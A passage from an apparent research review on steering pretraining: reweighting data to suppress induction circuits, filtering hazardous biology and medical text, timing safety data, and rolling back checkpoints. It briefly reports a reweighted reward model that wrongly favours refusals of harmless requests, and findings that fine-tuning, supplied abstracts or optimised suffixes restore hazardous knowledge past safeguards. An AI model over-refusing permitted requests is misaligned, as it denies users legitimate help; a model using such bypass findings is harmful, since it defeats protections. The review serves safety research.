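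In the 160-million-parameter model, changing the data weakened some heads, one of them by 0.26, while others grew stronger. A developer who measured only the target head would have overestimated how much the intervention weakened the circuit.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, removing the loss throughout on every token that completed a repeated pair, 31.7% of the total. These tokens stayed in the input, but the model was not trained to predict them. At step 5,000, its accuracy at copying random sequences was 13.3%, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for a model with the same number of tokens masked at random. At the end of training, its accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Extending the mask to near-matches, such as the same word with and without a leading space, covered 52.5% of tokens and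 reduced final copying accuracy by 89%.

Even then, some heads attended in the induction pattern. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, so they can form without any reward for copying. When the researchers inserted the output of a layer containing such heads into an untrained network, the highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, because some random heads already had a slight tendency to use the information.

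The suppression also raised the masked model's loss on ordinary text, to 3.76 nats at step 5,000, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. The damage was narrower than the loss suggests, because the final masked model did about as well as the ordinary one on 34 tasks that mostly required producing an answer rather than copying one, such as naming a country's capital after seeing examples (19.5% against 20.6%).

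### Susceptibilities

Patterning, a method developed at the AI safety research organisation Timaeus, calculates how to reweight the training data to produce a desired change in the model. It relies on a quantity that Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, called a susceptibility. A susceptibility measures how a component of the model would respond to a slight change in the mix of training data.

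The calculation uses many slightly altered copies of a checkpoint, sampled in much the same way as for the local learning coefficient. For a component $C$, let $\phi_C$ be how much the overall loss $L$ rises when only that component's weights vary. If $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ in context $x$, the component's susceptibility to that token is

$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big).$$

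The susceptibility is defined, up to a constant factor, as the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ changes as the token gains weight in the training data. The covariance gives the same number without retraining.

The sign is meaningful after subtracting the component's average over all tokens. A negative value means changes to the component that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, so the component probably helps predict that token. A positive value suggests that the component hinders prediction of that token.

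If each row of a matrix $\chi$ holds one component's susceptibilities, with a column for each token, then a small change $dh$ in the data weights changes the components' averages by $d\mu=\chi\,dh$. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reversed this equation:

$$dh=\chi^{+}\,d\mu.$$

The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{+}$ gives the smallest change in the data that would produce the desired change $d\mu$, or come as close to it as possible. The equation is exact only for very small changes, so it is not exact for a change large enough to prevent a circuit from forming.

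### Suppressing induction in a 3-million-parameter model

Wang and Murfet tried the method on a two-layer model with 16 attention heads and 3 million parameters. Most of the variation in its susceptibility matrix followed a single pattern shared by the heads. The second-strongest pattern accounted for only 2.2% of the variation. It separated the induction circuit from the rest of the model, and it also separated repeated token pairs from word endings. For this target, the equation reduces to reweighting each token according to how strongly it shows the pattern. But Wang and Murfet could identify the pattern as induction only because they already knew the circuit.

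The experiment used four models at each of four settings. The settings made the tokens that most strongly showed the induction pattern count 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in training. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form over about 20,000 steps, well past when they normally appear, and previous-token heads were weaker too. With weights of 2 and 4, induction heads formed earlier and scored higher. Ordinary runs usually produced one induction head, while runs at the highest weight often produced three.

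Setting the weight to zero prevented the circuit from forming, but the experiment tested no weights between 0 and 1, so it does not show how the effect varies with the weight. A weight of one half might only have delayed the circuit. The new weights also applied from the first step, so the experiment did not test whether a developer could stop a circuit that had begun to form. Wang and Murfet leave adjusting the weights during a run to future work.

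Suppression had side effects here as well. The models with a weight of zero had the highest loss on ordinary text, and this difference appeared at about the time the circuit would normally have formed. Their heads also responded differently to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. Calculating the weights took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall in larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster with model size than the computation needed to measure susceptibilities.

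### Choosing between two bracket-matching algorithms

In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two algorithms a model learned. Small transformers had to judge whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets was correctly nested, as "(())" is and "))((" is not. The training data left out every wrongly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. The missing sequences served as a test of which algorithm it had learned, since only a model that counts brackets would accept them.

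In theory, training tends to favour whichever of two equally accurate solutions has the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in models that had learned either a nesting algorithm or a counting algorithm, and looked for training examples that affected the two algorithms' coefficients differently. One group consisted of correctly nested sequences followed by two extra closing brackets. Giving these sequences more weight should raise the nesting algorithm's coefficient and so steer training towards counting.

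Wang and Murfet replaced about 18% of the training set with such sequences and trained 100 models. All 100 learned to count, and average accuracy on the test fell from 0.31 to 0.004. A second group of examples, chosen to favour nesting, raised average accuracy to 0.50 as intended, but not for the predicted reason. The examples were predicted to raise the counting algorithm's coefficient, but both algorithms' coefficients fell, and the nesting algorithm's fell further. They suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for the linear approximation.

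Both algorithms give the same, correct answer on every added example, so a person couldn't tell from the labels or the models' training accuracy which algorithm the data favours. They might also guess the direction of the effect wrong, because sequences that look almost correctly nested made the model less likely to learn to check nesting.

Suppression also didn't reduce training accuracy here, because counting did equally well on the training data. Induction has no such substitute in an ordinary transformer. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) supplied one by adding a built-in copying mechanism to language models, and found that the rest of the network had only 4 induction heads on sequences of 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The modified models also copied better overall. A developer could use this approach to keep a circuit out of the main network, but the model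 would still have the capability.

### A larger test, after pretraining

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and its scores then guide the fine-tuning of another model. This one was biased towards long answers with elaborate formatting. The researchers calculated a weight for each of 74,508 preference pairs and retrained the model from the same starting point.

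On test questions where the worse answer was longer or more elaborately formatted, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on questions where the better answer was longer or more elaborately formatted. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 66.4% compared with 66.9%. The same benchmark had supplied the target for the weights, so the test favoured them. On a second benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. Giving less weight to all pairs that favoured long answers worked much worse, so the calculated weights did more than penalise length.

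Side effects were easy to miss in the averages. On one set of harmless requests that a model should answer, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Because each weight was tied to one training pair, the researchers could trace much of the damage to pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal. The same weights, without recalculation, also reduced the bias in reward models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. This supports calculating weights on a small model, but the models came from one family and had already finished pretraining.

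### Early data with a lasting effect

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the influence of one example on another can peak or change sign when a model moves between stages of learning. Influence scores from a finished model may therefore be a poor guide to which examples mattered while a circuit was forming.

In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a 350-million-parameter model to rank training examples by their effect on the matching step of induction, once with a checkpoint from the period when the circuit was forming and once with a later one. They then used each ranking to choose early training data for a 1.485-billion-parameter model. After 1.2 billion tokens, the larger model's loss was 3.796 nats with the ranking from the formation period and 3.822 nats with the later ranking. The difference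 is small and comes from one run for each ranking, but it favours scoring examples near the time of the alarm.

In the main experiment, two models of the same size trained on the same 100 billion tokens in different orders. One model started with 1.2 billion tokens of circuit-building text, which first exercised both the previous-token and matching steps and then focused on matching alone. It then followed the ordinary training schedule. Both models developed the matching ability, but this one developed it earlier.

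At the end of training, the model with the special start had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 12.503, compared with 12.558 for the other model. The gap is 0.4%, or about 0.004 nats, but loss falls so slowly late in training that the model with the special start had already passed the other's final result by 82 billion tokens. The gap was nearly constant from 75 to 100 billion tokens. There was only one run for each order, so chance could account for some of the gap. At 3 billion tokens, the special start did better in all three pairs of runs with different starting weights, by 1.0% to 1.6%.

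The intervention changed only the order of the text, so any effect must come from that order. Changing the first 1.2% of a run can apparently have effects that outlast the intended difference in the circuit. This experiment promoted a useful circuit, but suppressing one could also have lasting effects. In a related experiment, 350-million-parameter models given the circuit-focused start later learned new facts more readily. Delaying induction might therefore slow other learning that depends on it.

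### How much influence to remove: an illustrative calculation

Chen, Luo and Pan concluded that influence towards the induction circuit accumulates steadily until the heads form. Suppose, as a simplification, that a capability emerges once a fixed amount has accumulated. Removing a share $s$ of the influence from the start then makes emergence take $1/(1-s)$ times as long. If it would normally come a fraction $e$ of the way through the run, postponing it past the end requires

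$$s\ge 1-e.$$

A developer who waits for an alarm has to remove more, because much of the influence has already accumulated. In Howe's experiments the alarm typically went off 84% of the way to emergence. If the same were true here, the required share would be

$$s\ge 1-\frac{0.16\,e}{1-0.84\,e}.$$

| Normal point of emergence | Share to remove from the start | Share to remove from the alarm onwards |
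|---|---|---|
| 1% of the run | 99% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 86% |
| 80% | 20% | 61% |

Induction appears in the first 1% of a Pythia run, so a developer would have to remove nearly all the influence towards it to keep it from forming before the run ends. Deleting the most influential 10% of examples removes at most about half of that influence, which would roughly double the time to emergence. For a capability that normally emerges halfway through a run, the same reduction could delay it until the end if the deletion began at the start of the run, but not if it began at the alarm. These estimates assume that a capability develops in proportion to the influence towards it, which is unlikely to be strictly true, and other capabilities may depend on a larger or smaller share of the data.

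### When a delay is worth having

Delaying the circuit's formation gives the developer time to confirm an alarm with a slower test, such as brief fine-tuning, or to prepare another intervention. It could also keep a late-forming capability out of the finished model if the reweighting continues until training ends. If the developer returns to the ordinary data before then, training will again favor forming the circuit.

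That pressure is strong for induction because copying improves predictions on much of the corpus. In the 1-billion-parameter experiment, nearly a third of the tokens completed a repeated pair. Training on each of these tokens favours the circuit, and if one head weakens, another can reduce the loss by copying in its place. Suppression has to remove most of the benefit of copying or provide an equally good alternative.

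A capability that helps with only one token in 100,000 would be a more promising target. The developer could remove nearly all the relevant text while barely raising the overall loss, and training would then put much less pressure on the model to relearn the capability. But to find that text, the developer needs a score for the circuit if using influence functions, or a measurable target inside the model or in its behaviour if using patterning. When the circuit isn't known, a behavioural test is the more realistic starting point.

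## Changing the data for a whole subject partway through

No known circuit in a model underlies its knowledge of hazardous biology, but the text that teaches it shares a subject, so a developer can look for that text with a classifier and intervene on a class of documents or tokens. In the largest experiments, the filter runs from the first step of pretraining. Those results are the benchmark for a filter that a developer switches on after an alarm, when the model has already trained on some of the text.

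### Filters that run from the first step

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless but cover background knowledge needed to make biological weapons. The strict version of their filter removed every document containing two or more specialist terms. A milder version, used only for the last 50 billion tokens, sent those documents to a small classifier that could readmit them. The strict filter removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training, and even the version with the classifier added less than 1% to the computation.

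The filtered models scored at about chance when the test compared the probabilities of the answers without listing them as options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

The AI company Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). It removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained a model of undisclosed "medium" size from scratch. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not change significantly.

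When Chen and colleagues compared filters, the classifier that did best on labelled test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check on documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The model trained on the result answered hazardous questions slightly better than a model trained on unfiltered data. Language models had written the test documents, and Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages were too different from them. Accuracy on labelled text is therefore a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered corpus and testing it.

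A document filter also has to keep or discard a whole page, even if an article on water-saving farms contains just one sentence about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, classified individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while protecting the neighbouring subject of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the documents a document filter rejected were not medical.

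They tried two versions. Masking lets the model read medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder. To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text:

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}\quad\text{at equal medical loss}.$$

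For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

These large slowdowns correspond to much smaller differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation $C$ increases. If medical loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 19% higher. The exam results are easier to interpret. After token filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in more distant subjects.

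### Further training, and information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of scientific papers on the hazardous subjects, over 10,000 steps. Scores on WMDP-Bio rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations when a chosen subject comes up. Circuit breaking soon failed under the same fine-tuning. It also failed after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which gave the filtered models no hazardous knowledge.

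Three hundred million tokens is a small amount of training, about 0.05% of the original run. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be a bigger obstacle than the computation, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to produce.

Filtering looks much weaker by a different measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the corpus, by token count, and trained models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before its loss on such papers matched an unfiltered model's. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000, or 0.0005% of its pretraining tokens. Token filtering raised this to 230,000. The figure was 150,000 when they also applied RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal representation of the subject towards a random vector.

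The two findings are compatible. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which probably takes far less text than learning enough to answer exam questions. The experiments also differ in model size and subject. But a claim that a filter resists further training means little unless the researchers say how they measured resistance. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning tests to future work.

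Filtering does not stop a model from using information that it reads after training, such as pages it finds through web search. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. Filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to the filter prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

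EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same experiments, points out that this could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. The company could connect the model to a library of sensitive material only for trusted users.

### Starting the filter late

Rathi and Radford also ran the most direct test of starting a filter partway through training. They trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the full corpus, then began masking medical tokens at different points. Starting 40% of the way through made the filter about ten times less effective than starting at the beginning. Under the same illustrative power law, a tenfold difference in slowdown means that medical loss is about 11% lower with the late filter than with the early one.

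A simple calculation suggests why the delay matters so much. Suppose that a model keeps all the medicine it has read and learns no more once the filter starts. If the filter starts a fraction $d$ of the way through the run, the finished model knows as much medicine as an unfiltered model of the same size that stopped at that point. The slowdown is then

$$\frac{1}{d},$$

or 2.5 for a filter that starts at 40% and 1.25 for one that starts at 80%. A late filter can do better than this only if the model forgets. It will do worse if hazardous text gets past the classifier, or if the model learns some of the subject from neighbouring ones.

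Rathi and Radford report these models' loss, but not their exam scores or how quickly fine-tuning restores the knowledge, both of which a developer would want to know. During fine-tuning, a model that once knew a subject may learn it faster than a model that never did, even if both have the same loss at the end of pretraining.

### How fast knowledge fades

Models usually forget individual training examples as training continues. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) tested image, speech and language models with privacy attacks, which try to recover information about particular training examples. They found that the attacks usually worked less well on examples that a model had not seen recently. They also showed that in the worst case a model can retain an example forever.

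In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions at controlled points in the training of 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they came only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on the same texts throughout the run. For isolated texts like these, filtering the last quarter of the data would remove the material that the finished model is most likely to have memorised.

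This looks more hopeful than the delayed medical filter, but isolated texts are an easy case because little else in the corpus would reinforce one invented person's birthday. Facts about disease support one another, and some also appear in biology texts that the filter keeps, so ordinary training may continue to reinforce them. Model size could matter too. Wei and colleagues found that models with 8 billion parameters memorised text after fewer repetitions than smaller models did, but they tested the effect of timing only at 1 billion parameters.

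In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted new facts into the training of OLMo-1B at three stages and measured how much of the model's improvement on those facts remained as training continued. The improvement shrank roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of further steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. The fitted decay constants were 0.19 to 0.26 at about 500 billion tokens and 0.15 to 0.24 at 1.5 trillion. At about 170 billion tokens, the results were mostly too unstable to fit. A developer who starts filtering late in a run leaves less training for the knowledge to fade in, and these figures give no reason to expect it to fade faster.

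Forgotten text can also come back. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses researchers could extract from a model as its training continued. Some became impossible to extract, then became extractable again at a later checkpoint, after the model had trained on text that shared short sequences of tokens with them. A model might therefore show no trace of a subject when tested soon after the filter starts but show knowledge of it later, even if the classifier blocks all the original documents.

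### Replacing the documents behind a fact

Another way to study a mid-run change is to repeat a short stretch of training with different documents. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They picked facts that the model first got right at an early checkpoint and continued to get right later. They then returned to the checkpoint before it, restored the optimiser's state and trained again up to that early checkpoint, replacing the documents that seemed relevant to those facts.

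The facts linked two names, such as Paris and France. In the first version of the experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that contained both names, which changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on these facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gave the most common answer. To suppress learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either name, which made up 17% to 44% of the data. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either version.

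Using a search engine to choose which documents to replace gave similarly partial results on exam questions. For each question, the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched its keywords. Accuracy on MMLU questions fell from 84.8% to 46.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 89.8% to 76.0% for the 1-billion-parameter model. The baseline was about 27%. Using a neural network to choose documents with similar meaning worked less well than matching keywords.

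The facts may have survived for several reasons. The model may have learned part of each fact before the repeated stretch began, or combined information from documents that each held only half of it. The search for names also missed documents that expressed a fact in other words. Nadkarni and colleagues did not separate these causes. The repeated stretches lasted only 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger.

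Whichever cause dominates, a developer who filters after an alarm should expect the same difficulty, because by the time a test detects that the model knows a fact, the most recent documents are only part of the reason. A filter narrow enough to keep most of the corpus may leave enough for the model to finish learning the fact, while the one filter that worked completely here removed up to two-fifths of the data. Filtering a whole subject for a long period might work better than filtering single facts for a few hundred steps, but this experiment cannot show whether it does.

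### Adding safety data at different points

A developer can also change what the corpus teaches about a subject without removing the subject. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when this change began. They made their safety data from harmful web pages. A language model rewrote some of these pages to keep the information while explaining the danger, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. For one set of models, they also marked harmful passages with a special tag.

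The safety data entered after 0, 20 or 60% of training. A fourth model, labelled 100%, never received it. The researchers generated answers in two ways. The first was standard sampling. The second, called SafeBeam, keeps ten candidate answers in progress and repeatedly discards the half that the model considers most likely to be followed by the harmful-content tag. The best starting point depended on the method:

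| Test | Safest start, standard sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing harmful text, straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after further fine-tuning on school mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with a suffix optimised to defeat refusals | little difference | 20% or 60% |

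Immediately after pretraining, the model that never received safety data was the least safe of the four under standard sampling. The models that received safety data from the start or after 20% of pretraining answered slightly more harmless requests under standard sampling, but refused slightly more of them under SafeBeam. Linear probes separated harmful from harmless text best in models trained on tagged data from the start, which may explain why SafeBeam worked best with those models.

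Average scores on seven tests of general ability were 37.2%, 36.7%, 35.6% and 36.1%, in order of starting point. Scores differed most on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, at 12.7%, 10.0%, 5.8% and 6.0%. Sam and colleagues credit the quality of the rewritten text. Another possibility is that the harmful pages contained many ordinary facts, which a model trained only on safe pages never saw.

These experiments don't test whether changing the data can fix a model that has already trained on harmful text. Before the safety data was introduced, the models trained only on text that had passed a safety filter, which for the 60% group meant the first 360 billion tokens. A developer who notices an unwanted capability forming would have a model that had trained on harmful pages from the start. Testing that case would require starting with ordinary, unfiltered text and switching partway through.

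Starting later also left time for less safety data. Sam and colleagues note that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, so quantity alone cannot explain the pattern. The error bars in their tests of standard sampling come from repeated sampling, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

These tests concern a model's tendency to comply with harmful requests more than its knowledge of a subject. O'Brien and colleagues argue that tendencies and knowledge need different treatment. A precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, and a model that never reads them lacks the fact. But a model can be toxic or willing to help with harm without knowing such facts, and it may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. That would explain why removing harmful text works for hazardous biology but left Sam and colleagues'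 safe-only model the least safe.

Glarou and Jaggi used the same three starting points, 0, 20 and 60% of the way through training, in an experiment on knowledge. At regular intervals, a training step used the removed medical documents as negative examples, raising the model's loss on them. With one such step for every 50 ordinary ones from the start of the run, the 1-billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with the unfiltered model. That was about 20 times as many as it needed after filtering alone.

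Starting this suppression later, with the same total number of suppression steps, made the knowledge even harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training a model uses much the same features for medicine as for other subjects, so suppressing medicine early damages them all. Larger models may separate the subjects sooner. At 521 million parameters, suppressing from the start gave about 85% of the resistance achieved by starting 60% of the way through training, with less harm to biology and general knowledge. But here too the ordinary training data had gone through the medical filter from the first step, so the experiment supports late suppression only for models that have read little medicine.

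### Choosing when to filter

To filter from the start, a developer must choose the subjects in advance and give up some harmless text for each one. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a filter that caught 98% of the hazardous documents but was right about only 44% of those it rejected, and so removed over 8% of the corpus. Harmless documents worth about 4.5% of the corpus went with the rest. If ten subjects each needed such a filter, and the filters made their mistakes independently, the developer would lose about

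$$1-(1-0.045)^{10}\approx 37\%$$

of the harmless text.

A filter that starts partway through training can be limited to subjects in which the model is making worrying progress, including ones nobody listed beforehand. The developer can also use the partly trained model to choose which text to filter. Rathi and Radford suggest ranking examples by their influence on the unwanted capability, as in the experiments on induction heads.

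The evidence is mixed on whether a model that has read some of the hazardous text is easier to train to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. The document-filtered model refused other requests almost as often as medical ones. A good filter used from the start therefore doesn't necessarily make refusals harder to teach.

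A late filter cannot keep the model from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. By the calculation above, a filter that starts halfway through gives about a twofold slowdown unless the model forgets, compared with 30-fold or 7,000-fold for filters that run from the start. A late filter helps most when the hazardous text is still to come. Developers often save specialised, high-quality data for the last stage of pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their final 50 billion tokens, and an alarm before that stage would leave time to filter that data.

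Adding a subject late in training is easier than removing it late. Rathi and Radford point out that because most of the benefit of filtering comes early, a developer could filter out a sensitive subject at first and later train it back into a separate version for trusted users, without repeating the whole run. Wei and colleagues' finding that their models best retained what they were trained on last also supports this. It is safer to leave out a subject already known to be dangerous, and restore it if tests justify that, than to include it and rely on an alarm. Late filtering is then a fallback for subjects that nobody thought to exclude.

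## Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

A rollback discards the most recent part of what the model has learned, which a filter started after an alarm does not do. The alternative is to remove the capability from the finished model, which Rathi and Radford, citing earlier work, describe as extremely hard. Developers have long rolled back pretraining runs to repair unstable training, in models with up to 540 billion parameters. There appears to be no published case of a developer doing so because of an unwanted capability.

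### The procedure

The developer chooses a checkpoint, loads its weights and optimiser state, and sets the data position and learning rate to match. The developer then decides what to change and resumes training. The new run can repeat the discarded stretch of data with the unwanted text removed, or skip ahead to text the model has not seen. Repeating the stretch makes it easier to compare the new run with the original.

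Rolling back is possible only if the checkpoint still exists. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, which is 8.4 billion tokens for the largest model. They deleted most of the older ones and kept roughly one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. To resume training from one of these, a developer must also have its optimiser state. At four bytes per number, the largest model's weights and the optimiser's two running averages take up about 4.5 terabytes per checkpoint. The 90 checkpoints saved at 5,000-step intervals would take up about 410 terabytes.

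Developers can still roll back a model if they have lost the optimiser's state. Nearly halfway through the largest model's pretraining, the K2 Team changed the data mixture and continued from the weights alone, raising the learning rate from almost zero to its peak over 1,000 steps. If the optimiser's state is restored, it is unlikely to carry an unwanted capability forward. With the team's settings, a gradient's contribution to the optimiser's longer-lasting average shrinks by 5% per step, so less than 1% of it remains after 100 steps.

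### Restarts after loss spikes

In 2022, Google's developers saw about 20 loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the training loss, while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch size during training, the developers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it.

When the loss diverged during training of Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, the developers restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, as Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe in *OPT*. They chose a checkpoint where the scaling factor that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero was at a healthy level, and after which the last layer's activations would shrink instead of growing without limit. A developer responding to a precursor would choose a checkpoint in much the same way, from measurements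 inside the model.

Some teams have since automated the decision. For *K2-V2* (2025), a model with 70 billion parameters, a monitor restarted training when the loss stayed high for several steps. If a spike came at step $t$ and the team saved checkpoints every $I$ steps, training resumed from

$$t_{\text{rollback}}=\left\lfloor\frac{t}{I}\right\rfloor I,$$

the latest checkpoint before the spike. The monitor ignored brief spikes, which often correct themselves, but longer ones had sometimes harmed the model's performance on other tests.

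The K2 Team used a similar monitor for the largest K2-Horizon model, but the run went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, about 0.14 trillion tokens or 1% of the run. A 7-billion-parameter model in the same family went back 22,124 steps, about 0.44 trillion tokens or 2% of its run.

Other teams deal with loss spikes without rolling back. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which trains a 300-billion-parameter model, skips the update that causes a spike and returns its data to the training stream later. *BioMatrix* (2026), which trains a biological model, left the spikes alone and found about the same validation loss before and after each one. Marin, an open model-building project, had a spike in a 32-billion-parameter run from which the loss did not fully recover, and skipping the bad step did not help. The team then added a step to the architecture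 that normalises the queries and keys in each attention head. They kept the optimiser's state and raised the learning rate gradually. The loss caught up within about 6.5 billion tokens, so a partly trained model can survive quite a large change when training resumes.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes the closest precedent for a capability rollback. A 3-billion-parameter model's loss looked normal after 1 trillion tokens, but tests on its checkpoints showed that it was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The developers traced the problem to a bug that gave different parts of the model correlated starting weights. They fixed it and restarted from the beginning, discarding 1 trillion tokens of training in a project whose final run used 11 trillion. The evidence came from behavioural tests of checkpoints, as it might for a dangerous capability. But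 the developers were trying to improve the model's abilities rather than remove one, and they could confirm the fix by training a smaller model with and without the bug.

### Why a capability is likely to return

A spike can depend on a particular batch reaching the model when its weights are in a particular state. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that many of the batches where spikes occurred contained long runs of repeated phrases. But the same text could cause a spike in one data order and not after reshuffling, or in a larger model and not in a smaller one.

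In the largest *K2-Horizon* run, resuming from a recent checkpoint often failed to get past a loss spike, but rolling back further worked. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within four steps of it. After a rollback to step 196,000, training passed the same point without a spike. More spikes followed about a thousand steps later, and the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. The team does not mention changing the data, so slightly different weights may have been enough to avoid the spikes.

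A circuit that improves predictions on much of the corpus will form even if the weights are slightly different. All 30 of Howe's ordinary runs learned to copy, although each started from different random weights. If a developer resumed one of them from a checkpoint before the alarm and changed nothing, copying would very probably emerge again at about the same step. Some harder abilities appear in only some runs, so a new data order might occasionally prevent one, but a developer couldn't count on that.

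The usual remedies for loss spikes don't remove the reason the capability forms. Skipping one batch removes very little of the data that forms the circuit. Lowering the learning rate could postpone emergence, as it did in Howe's experiments, and a developer might mistake the delay for success. The new run needs different data or a different training objective, so that the capability does less to reduce the loss.

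In the closest experimental test, Nadkarni and colleagues returned models to an earlier checkpoint and replaced the documents that seemed most relevant to certain facts. The models still learned many of those facts when training resumed.

### Unlearning by rewinding

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch, for instance when people withdraw permission to use their data. One method, *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024), is a formal version of rollback. Mu and Klabjan train a model for $T$ steps and keep the checkpoint from $K$ steps before the end. To delete examples, they load that checkpoint, train for $K$ steps on the remaining data and add random noise to the weights.

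Their guarantee compares the result, $U$, with a model $R$ that the same training method produces from the remaining data alone, including the final noise. For every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(U\in S)\le e^{\epsilon}P(R\in S)+\delta,$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, no test can reliably tell whether a model came from rewinding or from a fresh start.

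The price is the noise. It grows with the share of examples deleted and with a factor $h(K)$. When that share is small, their formula for the factor simplifies to roughly

$$h(K)\approx(1+\eta L)^T-(1+\eta L)^K,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. As an illustration, take 1,000 training steps and $\eta L=0.01$. Repeating the last half of training reduces the required noise by only 0.7%, and repeating the last 90% reduces it by 37%. The noise falls to zero only when $K=T$, which means training again from the start. The formula covers the worst case, in which a small difference between two runs grows at every step, so the real difference may be much smaller.

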